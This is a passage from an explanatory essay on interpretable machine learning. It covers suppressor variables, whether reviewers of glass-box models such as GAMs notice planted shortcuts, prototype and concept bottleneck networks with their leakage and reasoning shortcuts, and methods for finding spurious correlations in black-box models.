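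Removing $x_2$, which means setting $w_2$ to 0, makes the model much less accurate. If both variances are 1, the average squared error becomes $(w_1 - 1)^2 + w_1^2$. Its minimum is 0.5, at $w_1 = 0.5$, so the best model without $x_2$ explains 50% of the variance in $y$, down from 100%. Someone who tests a feature's relevance by deleting it and measuring the loss of accuracy would be right to conclude that $x_2$ matters a great deal for prediction, but that loss isn't evidence of any link between $x_2$ and $y$.

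In Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, the suppressor is breakfast. Doctors want to diagnose diabetes from blood glucose, but the patients have eaten. In the simulated data, glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast (say, in grams), $Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no effect on who has diabetes. Bayes' rule shows that the best possible model is an ordinary logistic regression:

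$$\text{log-odds of diabetes} = -43.7 + 0.4G - 0.16C.$$

At the same glucose reading, eating 25 more grams of carbohydrate lowers the model's log-odds of diabetes by 4, which divides the odds by about 55. This is correct, because a big breakfast explains a high reading that would otherwise point to diabetes. But it doesn't mean that eating more protects anyone. If a patient actually ate 25 more grams, their glucose reading would rise by 10 points, which would add 4 to the log-odds and cancel the reduction.

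The breakfast and asthma terms look alike on a plot because both are negative where a doctor would expect zero or a positive number. Each also makes its model more accurate on the records. But the breakfast term improves diagnosis, while using the asthma term to ration intensive care can kill people. The reader needs to know that breakfast raises glucose and that hospitals treat asthmatics differently to tell the terms apart, and neither model contains those facts.

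Suppressors can also make fairness checks misleading. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a disease that is equally common in both sexes and a blood marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model subtracts the normal level for each sex, so it needs a sex term. A doctor might take that term to mean that sex affects the disease, and deleting it to make the model fairer would add an error that depends on sex.

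Haufe and colleagues conclude that no trained model, however simple, has an unambiguous interpretation unless people know the causal structure of the data behind it. They explicitly include linear models and GAMs, and say that advocates of such models rarely state which conclusions a reader should be able to draw. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads a curve as a fact about the world. It applies less to Caruana and colleagues, who had warned that their curves depended on which other features were in the model.

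### Pattern and PatternGAM

Misreading a model's weights could do serious harm in brain imaging, where a surgeon might use them to decide which tissue is safe to cut. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) constructed a case with two measurement channels, only the first of which carried any signal from the task. The best linear classifier gave the second channel twice the weight of the first, though the second channel also varied much less, so it contributed less to the predictions than the weights suggest. Using both channels raised the correlation with the correct answer from 0.83 to 0.92.

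Their solution, called Pattern, turns the question around. A weight describes how to calculate the prediction from the measurements. Pattern estimates how strongly each measurement reflects the thing that the model predicts. For a linear model with predictions $\hat{y}$, the value for feature $j$ is

$$a_j = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}.$$

In the example where $x_1 = y - x_2$, the predictions equal $y$. The covariance of $x_1$ with $y$ is the variance of $y$, so $a_1 = 1$. The covariance of $x_2$ with $y$ is zero, so $a_2 = 0$, and the explanation omits the suppressor $x_2$ even though the model uses it. Breakfast is omitted in the same way, because the diabetes model's log-odds no longer depend on breakfast once the model has subtracted breakfast's effect on glucose.

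*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to GAMs. Its method, PatternGAM, rescales each curve. It fits a logistic regression with the curve's value for each patient as the only input, then multiplies the curve by the resulting coefficient. If the feature has no association with the outcome by itself, the coefficient is about zero and the curve becomes flat. A negative coefficient turns the curve upside down.

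When Clark and colleagues applied PatternGAM to a GAM that predicts deaths in hospital records, they found that some features were plain suppressors. Others were weakly informative, but the GAM used them in the opposite direction to their own association with death. Still others predicted death well on their own but had almost no role in the GAM, presumably because other features carried the same information.

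PatternGAM should therefore help with divided shortcuts. In the example with six near-identical asthma columns, each curve has an effect of −0.11. A logistic regression on any one curve would give it a coefficient of about 6, so all six refitted curves would show the shortcut's full effect of −0.66.

The test would not show that the asthma effect is misleading. Asthmatics in the invented records do die less often, so the asthma term passes with its sign and size unchanged. Haufe and colleagues say that an association with the outcome is only a minimum requirement for calling a feature important.

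Looking at one feature at a time can also hide a shortcut. Martin and Haufe point out that two features may be uninformative separately but very informative together. In the stars and moons example, knowing only that a shape is at the top, or only that it is on the right, doesn't help identify it, since half of the shapes in either position are stars. A one-feature check would find both positions irrelevant, even if the model relied on nothing else. Such a case would need the separate procedure that Clark and colleagues have for pairwise terms.

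Martin and Haufe's own proposal changes Shapley values, which measure a feature's importance by averaging how much the prediction changes when that feature becomes known. The ordinary version compares patients who happen to have the same glucose reading. The new one uses a causal graph to estimate what would happen if someone set the glucose level from outside. A glucose level set this way carries no information about breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gets an importance of zero. However, the method needs the correct graph, and anyone who could draw it would already know that breakfast doesn't protect against diabetes.

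### Why an exact account of the calculation still helps

Post hoc explanations share the glass box's problem and may also misstate the model's calculation, so none of this is an argument for going back to black boxes. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that most of the popular post hoc methods it examines also give importance to a suppressor. Pattern can be used with black boxes too. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) adapts it by applying it to a simple approximation of the model around each case.

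Haufe and colleagues accept that simple models can make some interpretations easier, for example because a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate. Their criticism is about drawing conclusions about the world from a model's calculation, so it does not refute Rudin's claim that a glass-box model shows that calculation faithfully.

For some purposes, people need to know how the model calculates its prediction. For a diabetic patient who ate 60 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast and has a glucose reading of 149, the model gives a 99.8% probability of diabetes. If a nurse types 160 instead of 60, the probability falls to less than 0.01%. The raw weight of −0.16 shows that the model is extremely sensitive to this entry, whereas Pattern's value of zero would suggest that breakfast hardly matters.

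The asthma term was useful in the same way. It was wrong about asthma, but it accurately described what the model would do with an asthmatic patient.

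## Do people notice a shortcut when the model shows it?

The Pittsburgh researchers noticed the asthma rule when they read it, but we can't infer from one case how often readers notice shortcuts. Published cases are also a biased sample, because researchers can't report the shortcuts they overlook. A reader may miss a shortcut because they never look at the term, because there is too much other information, or because they think of a plausible reason for it. They may also delete a term that looks wrong but works as it should. Several teams have studied people reading glass-box models, but most of these studies didn't include known shortcuts for them to find.

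### Terms that nobody reads

Besides the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairwise terms to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. It was trained on 195,901 patients with 3,956 features each and had 4,456 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 matched that of boosted trees. They call the model "surprisingly intelligible", but they show only the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients.

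Those six terms leave out most of the calculation. For the first patient, the model predicted a 93.3% chance of readmission, when the average was 8.9%. On the log-odds scale, the difference is

$$\ln\frac{0.933}{0.067} - \ln\frac{0.089}{0.911} \approx 2.63 + 2.32 = 4.95.$$

The patient's top six terms, four of which count hospital stays, add up to 1.49, or about 30% of that difference, and the other 4,450 terms account for the rest. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and say that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. Even so, reading three patients' terms is unlikely to reveal a shortcut that affects only a rare group.

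The order of the terms can also hide a shortcut. Caruana and colleagues ranked each patient's terms from the one that raised the predicted risk most to the one that lowered it most. The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, so it would come near the bottom, where a busy doctor is least likely to look. For reviewing a whole model, they suggest a ranking that combines several measures, including a term's largest effect on any patient. This would make it easier to find terms that strongly affect only a few people.

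### Reading every curve

A team can avoid this problem by making the model small enough to read in full. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) used records of 15,589 intensive-care stays at University Hospital Münster in Germany to predict which patients would need to return to intensive care, or would die, within three days of moving to an ordinary ward. They had 1,423 features, so they used an automatic procedure to cut the EBM to 80 curves and five heat maps.

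Two senior physicians and the model's developer then went through all 85 terms in four hours, just under three minutes per term. At that pace, reading the 4,456 terms of the 30-day readmission model would take about 210 hours, or more than five working weeks.

The reviewers had agreed beforehand to look for unequal health care, artefacts of how the data arose, contradictions of medical knowledge, and terms whose effect they couldn't work out. They flagged 33 of the 85 terms and removed 18, including all five heat maps.

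Five of the curves the reviewers removed used results from a blood-clotting test. One gave a lower risk to patients whose highest result in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. Histograms showing how many patients had each value helped the reviewers recognise that the hospital had changed how it measured clotting in 2019. The low risk came from the old procedure for heart-surgery patients, so the pattern would not hold for future patients.

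This was a real shortcut, and Hegselmann and colleagues report that nobody had raised the problem before the review. The case is good evidence that people reading a glass-box model can find a shortcut they weren't told about. But the histograms also helped reveal it, and anyone can plot those without training a model. The reviewers also knew the hospital well, and one of the physicians was responsible for the department's data systems. A reader from elsewhere might not have known about the old procedure.

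Nobody knows how many shortcuts the reviewers missed. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that the automatic procedure may have dropped important confounders, which the reviewers then could not have detected. For example, the reviewers found no curve that reflected unequal health care, but the procedure had left out sex, so they had no sex curve to examine. Other features might still have carried some of the same information.

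### Overloaded readers

The Münster reviewers had time to study the model by itself. People who use a model at work usually have a particular case to decide, and seeing how the model works can distract them from that case. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople in total estimated the prices of New York apartments. Most had help from a linear regression. They all saw the same predictions, but only some could also see the model's weights.

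The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had, so it far overpriced a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment that the researchers had invented for the test. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights were worse at correcting this mistake and stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't.

The first experiment also included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who had no model estimated its price most accurately, and people who could see the model's weights did worst.

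In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. The disadvantage returned in the fourth experiment, except among people who also saw a message pointing out the unusual mix of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had kept people from noticing what was odd about the apartment, and the results fit that explanation. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights of a larger model also did worst on ordinary apartments, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

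Seeing the weights did help in some ways. People who saw a model with only two features were better at guessing what it would predict. The researchers also used the weights to design the test, because they could see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights therefore helped people who were checking the model but hindered people who were using it, which is a reason to give reviewers the whole model but show users less of it by default.

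The bathroom problem is an error on an unusual case, not clearly a shortcut, and the participants were not experts in property or statistics. The experiments therefore show that a readable model can make people worse at catching errors, but they do not show that doctors reviewing a model would overlook a shortcut.

### Stories that make a wrong curve seem right

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, came closer to testing for shortcuts by planting problems in a dataset. They asked 11 data scientists at a large technology company to examine a model that used 1994 census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Six had a GAM, and five had a black box of boosted trees with explanations from the post hoc tool SHAP.

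The researchers had changed the ages of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data. This imitated a careless way of filling in missing values. The predictions then spiked at 38, so the model would overestimate the incomes of people who really were that age. The spike is the same kind of shortcut as the drop at 332 in the intensive-care data.

The researchers asked participants directly about the relationship between age and income, so participants couldn't miss the spike just by failing to look at it. They also scored answers leniently, counting any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests as noticing the problem.

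| Planted problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages changed to 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

Only the changed ages are clearly a shortcut. Most participants also missed the repeated education feature, and this kind of repetition can hide a shortcut, as the six asthma columns did. These numbers are only a rough guide because there were so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such readers who would notice the age spike is about 11% to 69%.

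Some participants saw the spike and rationalized it. One GAM user observed that age 38 had the strongest positive effect and added, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user compared averages in the data, found the same pattern and reported the highest possible confidence. That comparison was bound to match the model because the data contained the same false ages.

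Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. Of these, 49 saw the GAM's ordinary charts and 51 saw SHAP's. Few respondents mentioned any suspicion about the data or the model, and the GAM and SHAP groups did not differ significantly. This is the most relevant comparison in these studies, and it doesn't favour the glass box, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers counted suspicions of any kind, not just those about the spike, and the SHAP group also had a plot of age.

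GAM users did, however, read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and find them less tiring. The researchers showed other participants charts with the feature names swapped, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. In this group, GAM users had less confidence in the model than SHAP users did. A readable model may therefore help people notice when something is badly wrong, even if it didn't make them more likely to voice a suspicion.

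About two-thirds of those surveyed thought the model was ready to use, yet only 1.9% could accurately say what the vertical axis of the curves measured. People with more machine-learning experience read the charts better and were more reluctant to use the model. But one person with two months' experience worried about the spike, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs.

People who know the subject invent explanations too. The Münster reviewers reported that they tended to do so without clear evidence, and that they relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret. Such curves should get more scrutiny. For example, the reviewers kept the age curve despite a peak at 60 that had no obvious explanation.

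Caruana and colleagues also tried to explain odd details in their pneumonia model, presenting their explanations as guesses. They thought an apparent fall in risk after age 100 was probably overfitting, but might instead reflect people whose genes help them live long lives. For the jump in risk at about 86, they proposed retraining the model on other samples to see whether the jump persisted. That is a good test for overfitting, but it can't rule out a confounded effect, which would appear in every sample from the same hospitals.

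Readers' satisfaction with a model is a poor guide to how well they understand it. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, 108 people with management experience used small EBMs of bicycle hire to suggest ideas for running the business. They rated the models' usefulness at about 6 out of 7, but the researchers gave the participants' ideas an average of less than 2 out of 6, and most of the ideas only described the plots. The models contained no planted faults, so the study does not show how many shortcuts such readers would miss.

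### Rejecting a curve that is right

A suspicious reader may delete useful terms along with the shortcuts. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues showed eight plots to 12 doctors at the same hospital as in the Münster review. The plots came from a GAM that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in Boston. The researchers had chosen four that agreed with medical knowledge and four that contradicted it.

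The doctors could read the plots fairly well, answering 83% of the yes/no questions about them correctly, when guessing would give 50%. But when asked which plots should stay in the model, they agreed with one another hardly more than they would have by chance, scoring 0.01 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues explain that some doctors kept many of the plots and would have treated the predictions with caution, while others kept only what matched their medical knowledge. The final model would therefore depend heavily on who reviewed it.

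A term that contradicts medical knowledge may still be useful, so a strict doctor isn't necessarily a better reviewer. For example, such a doctor might delete the breakfast term from the diabetes model, which would make its diagnoses less accurate. Haufe and colleagues point out more generally that experts often won't expect a suppressor variable to matter, so an expert's surprise isn't enough to show that a model is wrong.

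None of these studies measured how often reviewers reject sound terms. In the 2022 review, the team removed six of the 18 terms partly because they contradicted medical knowledge, but had no independent way to check those decisions. The accuracy figures don't show whether reviewers rejected sound terms either, since the AUROC was 0.681 with all 80 single-feature curves and 0.680 after the reviewers had removed 13 of them. Accuracy would be a poor guide anyway, as the asthma example showed.

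Even a small tendency to reject sound terms can have a large effect, because most terms in a model are probably not shortcuts. Suppose that five of a model's 80 curves are shortcuts. If reviewers remove four of those five but also remove one in five of the sound curves, they will delete

$$4 + 0.2 \times 75 = 19$$

curves, of which 15 were sound. A long list of deleted curves is therefore no proof that a review has found many shortcuts.

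### What a direct test would need

Researchers could test this directly by planting known shortcuts in a medical dataset and randomly assigning doctors to review either a glass-box or a black-box model trained on it. Kaur and colleagues planted a shortcut and included a black-box group, but their participants were data scientists, who may know little about what affects income. The Münster review involved experts and a real shortcut, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the experts would have found the shortcut without the EBM.

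The choice of shortcuts would matter as much as the choice of readers. A test that used only curves with the wrong sign would be too easy, so some planted effects should have the right sign but the wrong size, or be spread over several columns. Some models should also contain surprising but sound terms, so that researchers can count false alarms and a doctor who rejects every curve doesn't get a perfect score.

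Such a test would have to be much larger than the reviews so far. Suppose 40% of doctors would find a planted shortcut with a glass box and 20% would find it with a black box. If each doctor reviewed one model, researchers would need about 80 doctors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer doctors could be enough if each reviewed several models.

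The result might also depend on which tools the black-box group received. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent effects of explanations on people's understanding and performance. A glass box that beats one post hoc tool might not beat another, and it might not beat plotting the data and asking the hospital how it collected them.

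## Does built-in interpretability help with images, text and sound?

The glass-box models so far work on tables, where each column means something by itself, but a single pixel in a photo doesn't. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so a GAM for such photos would have 150,528 curves, and people would learn little from plotting them. One curve might show that the predicted chance of a crow rises as a particular pixel gets darker, but that pixel could fall on a wing in one photo and on a branch in the next. If the bird moves slightly to the left, many of the inputs change even though the bird is the same.

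Words are easier to interpret than pixels, but a GAM with one curve for each word's count ignores word order, so it must give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. Sound has the same problem as pixels, because starting a recording slightly later shifts every measurement in it.

To build a readable model for images, text or sound, researchers let a neural network turn the raw input into a smaller set of meaningful quantities, and make only the last step readable. These quantities are similarities to stored examples in a prototype network, and named concepts, such as "black wings", in a concept bottleneck model.

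### Prototype networks

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photo in four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the photo into a 7-by-7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of numbers that describes one region.
2. The model compares every cell with 2,000 stored prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype comes from a patch of a real training photo, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
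3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the score of the most similar cell.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each species.

The similarity score is

$$s = \ln\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists of numbers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. In one example, a photo scored 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore $\epsilon$, those scores mean squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

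Training first arranges the prototypes so that each photo has a region close to a prototype of its own species and far from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo, so that people can look at it. Finally, it adjusts the weights. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes.

*This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the training images. The design guarantees the first two but not the third. A network that people can't interpret calculates the distances between image patches and prototypes, so a reader can see that the model matched two patches but not whether it matched them on shape, colour or lighting.

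Prototypes can be shortcuts. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) mentions prototypes that match text on lung X-rays and others that match patches of sky, sea or foliage. In the paper's main illustration, every training photo of one seabird, the crested auklet, has a blue square on it. The network learns the square as a prototype, then misclassifies auklets without a square and other birds with one. The design doesn't prevent this shortcut but makes it easy to spot, because anyone who looks through the auklet prototypes will find a blue square.

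Chen and colleagues also noticed prototypes of the background, and they use an algorithm to remove them. The training patches most similar to a background prototype usually come from several species, so the algorithm deletes any prototype whose closest patches are mixed in this way. This probably deletes the harmless backgrounds and keeps the harmful ones. If sky appears behind all kinds of birds, the patches closest to a sky prototype will come from many species, and the algorithm will delete it. But if only the auklets appear in front of the sea, the patches closest to a sea prototype will all come from auklet photos, and the algorithm will keep it.

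Someone therefore has to look at the prototypes. The Münster reviewers spent just under three minutes on each term. At that pace, reviewing 2,000 prototypes would take about 94 hours, though a patch of a bird is probably quicker to judge than a medical curve. Some shortcuts, such as subtle differences in image processing between hospitals, would also be invisible in the patches.

### Concept bottleneck models

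Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the prediction into two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

One network takes a knee X-ray and predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A second model then grades the arthritis from those concepts alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that concept and get a new grade. This approach requires someone to label the concepts in the training images. For one set of bird photos, there were 112 concepts to label, including wing colour and beak shape.

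Developers can train $f$ on the true concepts, or train $g$ first and then fit $f$ to its predictions. They can also train both parts together by minimising

$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j},$$

where $L_Y$ is the error in the label, $L_{C_j}$ is the error in concept $j$ and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, nothing ties the middle of the model to the concept names any more, and the result is an ordinary black box. On the bird photos, the jointly trained model misclassified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. On the knee X-rays it was slightly more accurate than the standard network.

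Another test by Koh and colleagues offers some of the best evidence for prevention. They cut birds out of their photos and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test photos, while the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48.2% and 49.6%. The researchers explain that many species share a concept such as black wings, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training, which makes the background a weaker clue to the concept than to the species.

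This is a real improvement, but the models still got almost half the photos wrong. The bottleneck made the shortcut harder to learn but did not remove it. All birds of a species had the same concept labels and the same kind of background, so a network could have predicted every concept from the background alone.

It is also unclear whether the bottleneck itself caused the improvement, because the bottleneck models learned from 112 concept labels that the standard network never received. A fairer comparison would be with a black box that learns to predict the same concepts as a side task. Koh and colleagues trained one on the ordinary photos, where it had the lowest error of any model (16.2%), but they did not include it in their background comparison.

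The choice of concepts matters too, and Koh and colleagues wouldn't expect an arbitrary set to make a model more robust. If one concept were "webbed feet", the network might learn to detect water instead. Its concept predictions would still look accurate on test photos with the same link between the two.

### Concepts that carry extra information

Most concept bottleneck models pass on a score, such as a 95% probability of black wings, rather than a yes or no. The score can contain information unrelated to the named concept, which researchers call leakage.

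Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a single concept, "cloudy lung". Half of its X-rays come from hospital A, where every patient has pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where nobody does. All the lungs are cloudy, so the true concept is useless for the diagnosis. But because the scanners differ, the network gives images from A a "cloudy lung" score of 0.95 and images from B a score of 0.85. The last step can then diagnose every patient correctly by using 0.9 as a cutoff. The model appears to base its diagnosis on cloudy lungs, but it actually relies on which hospital the X-ray came from.

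*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

$$I(y;\hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c),$$

where $y$ is the label, $c$ the concepts as yes or no, $\hat{c}$ the scores and $H$ the remaining uncertainty. In the example, knowing that the lungs are cloudy leaves one bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis, as much as a coin toss. Knowing the score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

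Real models behave this way. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes tests on datasets whose concepts contain no information about the label. Models that passed along concept scores still classified the data accurately. Rounding the scores to yes or no reduced accuracy to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

Rounding limits the last step to the concepts, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that this can make the predictions much worse. Rounding also doesn't help if the network used a shortcut to predict the concept.

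Accuracy doesn't reliably reveal leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) presents pairs of models that predict concepts and labels about equally well but leak different amounts. A low leakage score can also mislead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), three model designs score between 0.05 and 0.11 on one measure of leakage, while a fourth scores 0.002. But the fourth predicts the label directly from the image, so its concepts don't explain the prediction.

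*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more direct check for leakage, based on the concepts least related to the label. If a simple classifier predicts the label better from the model's values for those concepts than from their true values, the model's values must contain leaked information. This check works only on data with concept labels.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

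Labelling concepts is expensive, so some developers write the last step themselves as logical rules and train the network to learn the concepts from the final labels. A self-driving car might have a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network confuses pedestrians with red lights, the car will still stop whenever it should, so training will never correct the mistake. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls this a reasoning shortcut, which it defines as a solution that fits the training labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts.

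*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a case where a car stops for a pedestrian, but the explanation given is a red light that isn't there. Anyone who compares the explanation with the picture can catch this error, but testing whether the car stops correctly won't reveal it. The confusion becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights.

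Wrong concepts can be extremely common among the solutions that fit. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, use the example of a model that looks at two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. Nobody tells it what the digits are. Suppose it sees every possible pair in training and reads both images with the same network. It will get every answer right if it reads even digits as even and odd digits as odd, even if it reads a 4 as an 8. It will also get every answer right if it swaps even and odd throughout. Either way, there are five possible readings for each of the ten digits, so the number of ways to get perfect results is

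$$2 \times 5^{10} = 19{,}531{,}250.$$

Only one of them reads all the digits correctly.

A more informative label can solve the problem. If the model has to predict the sum itself, two images of the digit $d$ must add up to $2d$, so the network has to read each of them as $d$. But this argument needs varied training data. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) considers pairs of digits from 0 to 3 that always add up to 3. A network that reads every digit $d$ as $3-d$ also satisfies this rule, since

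$$(3-a)+(3-b) = 6-(a+b) = 3.$$

The paper traces reasoning shortcuts to symmetries like this one.

A model that also learns the last step can go wrong in more ways. In another of Bortolotti and colleagues' examples, the training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one. The model can then reduce each digit to 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair but the wrong one for every missing pair.

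Bortolotti and colleagues also give conditions under which training is certain to recover the right concepts. They assume that the input determines the concepts, which rules out illegible digits, and that the concepts determine the label. They then count the combinations of concepts and last step that reproduce every training label, and subtract those with the intended meaning. If none are left, the model can't learn a reasoning shortcut, under suitable assumptions. It may still number the concepts differently or swap yes and no, as long as the last step reverses the change.

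These conditions are hard to use in practice because counting the alternatives requires knowing the true concepts and how they determine the label. The problem resembles the two asthma worlds, where different explanations fitted the same records. In Bortolotti and colleagues' experiments, existing methods often failed to meet the conditions, even when combined with several techniques for avoiding reasoning shortcuts.

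Labelling the concepts directly rules out many of the alternatives. But Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that concepts chosen by experts don't transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

### Explaining black boxes when the shortcut is unknown

If readable designs have these problems, developers might do just as well by training a black box and searching it for shortcuts. In 2022, the evidence for this approach was discouraging. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photos of dogs. Each signal always appeared with the same class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images from other classes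 and checked that the prediction switched to the linked class more than 85% of the time.

They then tried three kinds of post hoc explanation: heatmaps of the important parts of an image; TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a user-defined concept; and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

Heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when researchers already knew about it and looked at images that contained it. But they also tended to give false alarms, highlighting the tag in networks that ignored it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, with fewer false alarms. No method reliably detected the blurred background.

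Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median rating for the models with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with each kind of explanation, so explanations may have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both TCAV and a warning about possible shortcuts.

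This is good evidence that common post hoc tools don't help much with an unknown shortcut. Nobody in the study saw a glass-box model, so the results don't show whether those models do better.

### Newer searches, with less prior knowledge

Recent methods search for shortcuts that nobody has named in advance. One of them, SpRAy, makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps. If a network relies on the mouth in some photos and on a watermark in others, the photos should fall into two groups.

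In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested this on nine versions of five datasets. The shortcuts were strong. On one set of tissue images, where colour correlated with both hospital and cancer, a network was 99.0% accurate on validation images with the same pattern, but only 55.3% accurate on images where colour no longer correlated with cancer.

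SpRAy produced usable groups for five of the nine versions. It worked best on a simple artificial dataset where the shortcut was a bright or dark background. It failed on photos where the planned shortcut was a person's gender, often grouping people by background colour instead. In one set of tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures. These patterns may have been real shortcuts that the researchers hadn't planned, but the researchers had no labels to check this.

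The test was hard, since most versions had only 1,000 images, with ten in each group that broke the pattern. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so the researchers drew the groups by hand. But they had a big advantage in knowing which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results.

Another method in the study, CFKD, instead needs an expert who can classify the images correctly, even without knowing the shortcut. CFKD changes an image until the network's prediction flips, then asks the expert whether the image belongs to the new class. If it doesn't, the network must have responded to something irrelevant. Delzer and Bender used a second network as the expert and trained it on data without the shortcut, which a hospital might not have.

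For text, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses language models for much of the search for shortcuts. One language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a small automated test that can run on any text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and UNMASK checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

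Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK to two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including negation and words that appear in both sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by about 10 in the data, yet neither classifier used it, so the final check is needed to tell whether a classifier relies on a pattern found in the data.

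On film reviews, UNMASK selected words that express approval or disapproval, but its last step correctly rejected all 13 patterns it could test. On toxic and harmless comments, it found that both classifiers relied on mentions of certain groups of people. It recovered six of the eight groups that people had labelled in the data, missing "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words found only insults.

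UNMASK can find only patterns that fit into a short computer test, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. The experiments also don't show what share of the existing shortcuts it found, because nobody has a complete list of them.

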